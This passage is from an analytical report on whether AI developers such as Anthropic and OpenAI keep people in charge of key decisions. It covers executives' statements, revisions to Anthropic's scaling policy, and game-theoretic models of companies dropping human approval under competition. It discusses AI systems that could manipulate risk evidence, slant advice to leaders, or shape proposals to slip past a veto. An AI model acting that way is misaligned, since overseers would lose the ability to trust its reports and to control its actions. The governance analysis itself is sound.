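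He then distinguished governing people from automating tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had mixed views on automation and said some of it might need limits, such as AI that builds its own successors, which might improve faster than people could control. Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors "fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding".

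Axios stood by its report. Its evidence for what employees believe is hard to check, but Amodei's public statements give it some support. Mills reports that Amodei said in February that people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions, though society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and order people around. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. These remarks are consistent with his denial if he meant medical treatment and laboratory work rather than government.

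A frontier developer's key decisions don't clearly belong on either side of his distinction. Starting a training run or loosening the oversight of agents can affect far more people than a car or a piece of software does, though it isn't governing a country. His argument about legitimacy doesn't settle who should make such decisions, because nobody elected Anthropic's founders. An outsider who cares about democracy might object to seven founders making them almost as much as to an AI making them. The warning about successors is more relevant, and the word "understanding" implies that people must do more than give formal approval. But the warning is a judgment about what would be safe, and Anthropic could revise it if Claude's record improved.

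Altman's position has a similar gap. In November 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be to his shame if OpenAI weren't the first big company run by an AI chief executive. This doesn't contradict his later remarks, since a person can want AI to run companies while people run society. But it weakens the objection from personal power, that the heads of AI companies will be the last people to accept AI running their companies. He may have been half joking, though, and he hasn't yet had to decide whether to give up his job to an AI.

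Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they repeat slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. He is right that the products are similar, and OpenAI has set itself a date for an automated AI researcher. But everyone in this dispute had something to gain from sounding protective of human control. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that some AI leaders worry that talk of a handover feeds a public backlash, and that Anthropic's new shares fell below their offering price on the day Amodei replied.

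### Whether the statements bind anyone

None of these statements commits a company to anything. A shareholder might sue over a false statement of fact, but courts seldom treat a general opinion about human agency as one. Amodei could rely on Claude for every decision he makes at Anthropic without breaking a promise in his post. Anthropic says in its prospectus only that it is considering whether to reserve some decisions for people.

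OpenAI has made a firmer commitment in a memorandum it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum lets the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial company's board, so he has some distance from its profits. Stokel-Walker reports that the company's rules otherwise leave the release decision to Altman or someone he designates, after an internal group has assessed the risks.

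The state would have grounds to complain if OpenAI ignored the committee, but not if the committee approved every release on the basis of assessments written by AI systems. Amodei or Altman could make a stronger commitment by publishing a list of decisions he would not make without evidence from people who had done their own tests, but neither appears to have done so.

### Delegating to gain power

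A leader may gain power by delegating to AI if it helps her company beat its rivals. The objection so far rests on the assumption that she loses power. Suppose a chief executive who reviews everything herself keeps 90% of the real say over her company, but slows it down so much that it has only a 20% chance of leading the industry. If she delegates widely, she keeps 40% of the say and the company's chance of leading rises to 60%.

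| | Reviews everything | Delegates widely |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of real authority in the company | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of leading, with a close rival | 20% | 60% |
| Expected say over the leading company | 18% | 24% |
| Chance of leading, with no close rival | 80% | 80% |
| Expected say over the leading company | 72% | 32% |

An executive who cares only about power over the leading company delegates her decisions to AI only if she has a close rival. The numbers are invented, and a leader may prefer real control of a smaller company, as many of Wasserman's founders apparently did. But the objection depends on ambition keeping people in charge, and in a race the most ambitious leaders may have the strongest reason to delegate.

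The same thing can happen inside a company, where an executive who uses AI to prepare her arguments and anticipate her colleagues' objections should win more disputes than one who works alone, so the others will start using it too. Anthropic's arrangement has an advantage over Meta's because seven founders who share a vote can question each other's reasoning, while nobody can outvote Zuckerberg. That advantage shrinks if all seven take advice from Claude, because when its advice is slanted the same way in each conversation, the founders may take their agreement as confirmation that they are right.

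Most people who want power also want to know what is going on, which gives them a reason to keep independent sources. Politicians and monarchs have often kept several advisers who disliked each other, so that no single adviser could control what they heard. A chief executive could do the same by consulting AI systems from different companies and a few trusted people. But she will do this only if she sees the AI as a possible rival. Executives usually watch for colleagues who want their jobs, and an AI assistant that never asks for credit or a promotion gives them little reason for suspicion.

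### A veto that is rarely used

Skeptics can reply that a leader can control proposals without rejecting many of them. If the people or systems making them can predict what she will reject, they won't propose it, so a 99% approval rate may show that her veto works.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, analyzes what happens when one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep things as they are. Suppose a developer's agents do 20% of their work without human review, and the chief executive thinks 30% would be ideal. The AI system that drafts the policy favors speed and would propose 100% if nobody could refuse. She prefers anything between 20% and 40% to the present arrangement, so the system can get her approval for just under 40%. People still review about 60% of the work because she could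 veto a higher figure, even though she never uses the veto.

This can happen without the AI plotting against her, because a developer that trains its systems on which proposals get approved will tend to get systems that propose what leaders approve. So the reply is a good one, and it explains why counting refusals is a poor test of control. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that leaders are still prepared to refuse, which makes the threat of refusal believable.

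But the veto protects her less than it first appears to. She ends up almost exactly as far from her ideal as she began, but on the other side, because the system that writes the proposal gets nearly all the benefit. The veto also works only if she can tell a policy that leaves 40% of the work unreviewed from one that leaves 80%. If she learns the figure only from the system that drafted the policy, her veto does not constrain it, and training on approvals may reward proposals whose faults she can't see.

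A close rival weakens the veto further, even if her information is perfect. Refusing a proposal no longer keeps things as they are, because her company falls behind while she waits for a better one. If she comes to think that falling behind would be as bad as leaving 60% of the work unreviewed, she will approve any proposal that leaves less than that unreviewed, even though her formal right to refuse hasn't changed. Founders such as Anthropic's can refuse without fear that shareholders will dismiss them, but their special shares don't protect them from a competitor that approves such proposals.

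## Competition and speed: Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, mainly because its rivals might not pause too. The promise covered safeguards, not who makes key decisions. But keeping people in charge of those decisions also takes time that a rival can use to get ahead, so how Anthropic treated its promise to pause is a fair guide to how a developer might treat a commitment to human control.

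### The policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then rules. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave Anthropic more flexibility in judging capabilities but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. As an exception, Anthropic said in version 2.2, from May 2025, that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the danger.

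Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes something like that exception the general rule. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay that applies only to "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

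| If Anthropic's safeguards fall short and... | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor is close | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| all close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| a close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic used the exception | No commitment to delay |

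The bottom row describes a race against a careless rival, when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep and would matter most.

The change also gave Anthropic's leaders more discretion. Under the old rules, the company had to pause if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, whatever its leaders thought of the risk. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, based on a Risk Report that staff draft every three to six months. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which gives more people formal authority over the decision. But the AI agent in the Herdagdelen experiment had a lot of influence over this kind of judgment call. A fixed rule leaves fewer judgments for an adviser to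 influence, although someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

One of the industry recommendations addresses the deference scenario. Anthropic expects that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and may be good at deceiving people. In that case, it recommends that developers consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This is sensible advice, but Anthropic won't promise to follow it alone. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work, having AI analyze the logs, and getting at least one outside review.

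Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, and some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. But a policy that a company can revise five times in five months is a weak guarantee. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people the policy is meant to restrain can loosen it.

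### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of the new version that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

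Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time its models became very dangerous, but politicians had turned to economic growth and competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", and expects developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

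These are good reasons not to promise a safeguard that no company can build, but weaker reasons to drop the pause. A company can stop whether or not the safeguard exists, and the original promise was meant for cases where the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic separately argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it expected to face such a choice later.

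Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any developer's safety promises as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic has little answer, because it had hoped its policy would persuade rivals to adopt similar ones, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. If rivals followed Anthropic in making the promise, they may also follow it in dropping it. Anthropic can point out that its earlier policy already made an exception for reckless competitors, but an exception it might use in an emergency gives it much less latitude than having no commitment in ordinary circumstances.

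### What Anthropic told investors about "closing the loop"

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company thinks a lot depends on speed. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using Claude to build Claude's successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

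According to CBS News, the same document says that successive models could inherit flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Reuters' *Safer AI through more powerful models* points to a related tension in Anthropic's belief that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, criticized the company for racing to build AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

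Anthropic may have exaggerated its unwillingness to slow down alone, because a prospectus is partly a sales document and investors like to hear that a company won't fall behind on purpose. Five weeks after filing, it announced the delay to its next flagship model, although no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI had also paused by itself in the summer. Both companies have so far been more cautious than a reader of Anthropic's prospectus would expect.

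### Why speed makes human approval more expensive

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, which limits the total gain. Pistillo and colleagues apply this idea, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research, where the steps people still do become the slow part.

A research cycle might take nine days of work and one day of human approval. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the work but approval still takes a day.

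| Speed of the work | Days of work | Days of approval | Whole cycle | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 9 | 1 | 10 days | 1.1 times faster |
| 9 times faster | 1 | 1 | 2 days | 2 times faster |
| 90 times faster | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 days | 11 times faster |

Suppose a cycle starts as nine days of work and one day of approval. If the work becomes s times faster, removing approval makes the whole cycle 1 + s/9 times faster. Approval still takes a day, but when s is 90, the company could do ten cycles of work in that day instead of a ninth of one. If the company keeps the approval step, it can never run more than ten times faster than it did originally, however good its AI becomes.

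Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input" from its staff. If no human input were needed, each session could in principle finish in about a fifth of the time.

That doesn't mean Anthropic as a whole could go five times faster. A researcher may run several sessions at once, so she doesn't necessarily lose the time one session spends waiting. Much of the waiting is probably for her next instruction rather than her approval, and without the instruction the session might do useless work. Large training runs also take weeks or months of computing, and AI agents can't shorten them much just by writing code faster. If a cycle includes 60 days of training, a day of approval adds less than 2% to it. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against approving every experiment by hand, and a weaker one against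 approving each large training run.

### When two competing companies both drop approval

The gain in speed matters more when a rival can have it too. In a simple model, two equally good companies compete for a prize worth V, such as industry leadership. Each decides whether to keep human approval or drop it. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one drops approval, its chance rises by g and the other's falls by g. A company that drops approval also takes on c, its own expected loss from mistakes that people would have caught.

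A company that drops approval gains g × V and loses c, whatever the other company does. So both drop it if g × V is greater than c, and keep it if g × V is less than c. The payoffs below use V = 100, g = 20 percentage points and c = 5.

| | Company B keeps approval | Company B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps approval | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 65 |
| Company A drops approval | A gets 65, B gets 30 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

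Each company does better by dropping approval, but when both drop it, they get 45 instead of 50 and neither has gained an advantage over the other. If dropping approval improved a company's chances by only 2 points, that gain would not make up for the 5 points lost, and both would keep it. The gain, g, grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work, so the same two companies can move from the safe outcome to the dangerous one without either becoming more reckless.

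The size of the prize also matters. Pistillo and colleagues cite the companies' own expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. If that raised V to 1,000, an advantage of more than half a percentage point would make both companies drop approval. A lasting lead also removes a common reason for restraint in such games. When companies compete repeatedly, each may behave well because the other can retaliate next time, but that threat doesn't deter a company that expects the current round to settle the contest.

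Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed a more detailed version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams of differing skill each choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if skipping precautions affects who wins more than skill does. Greater enmity, meaning how bad each team thinks a rival's win would be, can also increase it. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and in this model a leader with that belief would accept more risk to win.

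The two-company game leaves out some of the benefits of caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract talented staff and competitors copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. If good researchers prefer a company where people make the decisions, dropping human approval makes recruiting harder as well as causing mistakes, so c is larger. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Anthropic would therefore have to stay near the front of the race to restrain it.

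Haste may also harm companies more than they realize. During its recent delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Many of them may have been minor, but leaders who learn of problems like these have a selfish reason to slow down. Leaders who never look for them will underestimate c.

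### Keeping people in charge of a few large decisions

A developer could let AI agents run its experiments without interruption and leave only about ten large decisions a year to people. Even if all work stopped for three days for each decision, the reviews would take 30 days a year, and dropping them would make the company only about 9% faster. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model was longer than all ten reviews would be together. A company that can accept such a delay can also accept having people make its largest decisions.

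This is the strongest reply to the argument from competition, and it is persuasive as long as large decisions stay rare and people can understand them in a few days. If faster research brought 100 such decisions a year, three-day reviews would take up 300 days, and dropping them would make the company 5.6 times faster. The same would be true if there were still only ten decisions but each took 30 days to understand. Work on other projects would continue during a review, so the delay would be smaller than this, but it would still grow as decisions became more frequent or took longer to understand.

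Some key decisions are likely to stay rare. A developer can start only so many large training runs a year because each one occupies a huge number of chips for weeks. Developers can also delay public releases without slowing research much, since staff can keep using the new model while others review it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of its new frontier models, which loses sales but doesn't necessarily put the company behind its competitors. Keeping a new model from the company's own researchers slows research much more. Anthropic has done this too, by postponing the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

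Decisions about research direction or the oversight of agents have no such limit. A company needs no extra chips to give its agents wider permissions, and when thousands of agents are waiting for permission, someone may have to decide every day. If managers grouped these requests into one decision a month, each request would wait up to a month, or people would have to approve a general rule without knowing how the agents would use it.

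The difficulty of assessing models is already a problem. Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk took longer than producing more powerful models, so someone who insisted on clear evidence before approving a model would often still be waiting when its successor was ready. Even if the decision were reserved for her, she would have to either stop the company until the evidence arrived, losing a lot of ground to competitors, or approve the model without it.

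### Coordination and its progress by December 2026

If people can't take their time over decisions while rivals move fast, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. AI company employees wrote a letter about this in July 2026. In September, according to NPR, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon argued that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American developers easier to reach. NPR also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who wanted the global race to slow down or stop.

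Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, which proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would control the pace of development together. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

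By early December, the part of the plan involving evaluators had progressed the furthest. Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had signed its own agreements. But Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Anthropic has also given less access than it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. Governments had done less. The White House accord was voluntary, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but no limit on speed.

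On November 30, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace development at the frontier. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of what he recommended for everyone, and said it might lengthen this over time. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the wait a developer will accept on its own.

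A compulsory wait could do a lot for human control. If every developer had to wait 60 days, its leaders could use that time to examine the new model without falling behind, and they would gain nothing by skipping the review. No law could make them use the time well, and they could still approve the model on the last day after reading an AI's summary, but they could no longer blame competition for a poor review. If only Anthropic waited, its leaders would have some time for review, but rivals could still gain an advantage by not waiting.

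Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This brings back a promise to stop, but it now depends on the company's own beliefs, whereas the 2023 policy set thresholds in advance. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover that he was wrong. This objection becomes more serious as AI systems produce more of the evidence Amodei would need.

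Evaluators could help with this, and could also help competitors trust one another. Anthropic still promises to match its rivals' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and evaluators inside every company could supply that evidence. But what they publish matters, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before could have this effect. A report that Anthropic's leaders still examine the evidence themselves before a major training run would have the opposite effect, because it would show OpenAI that it could do the same without falling behind. No evaluator appears to have published such a report.
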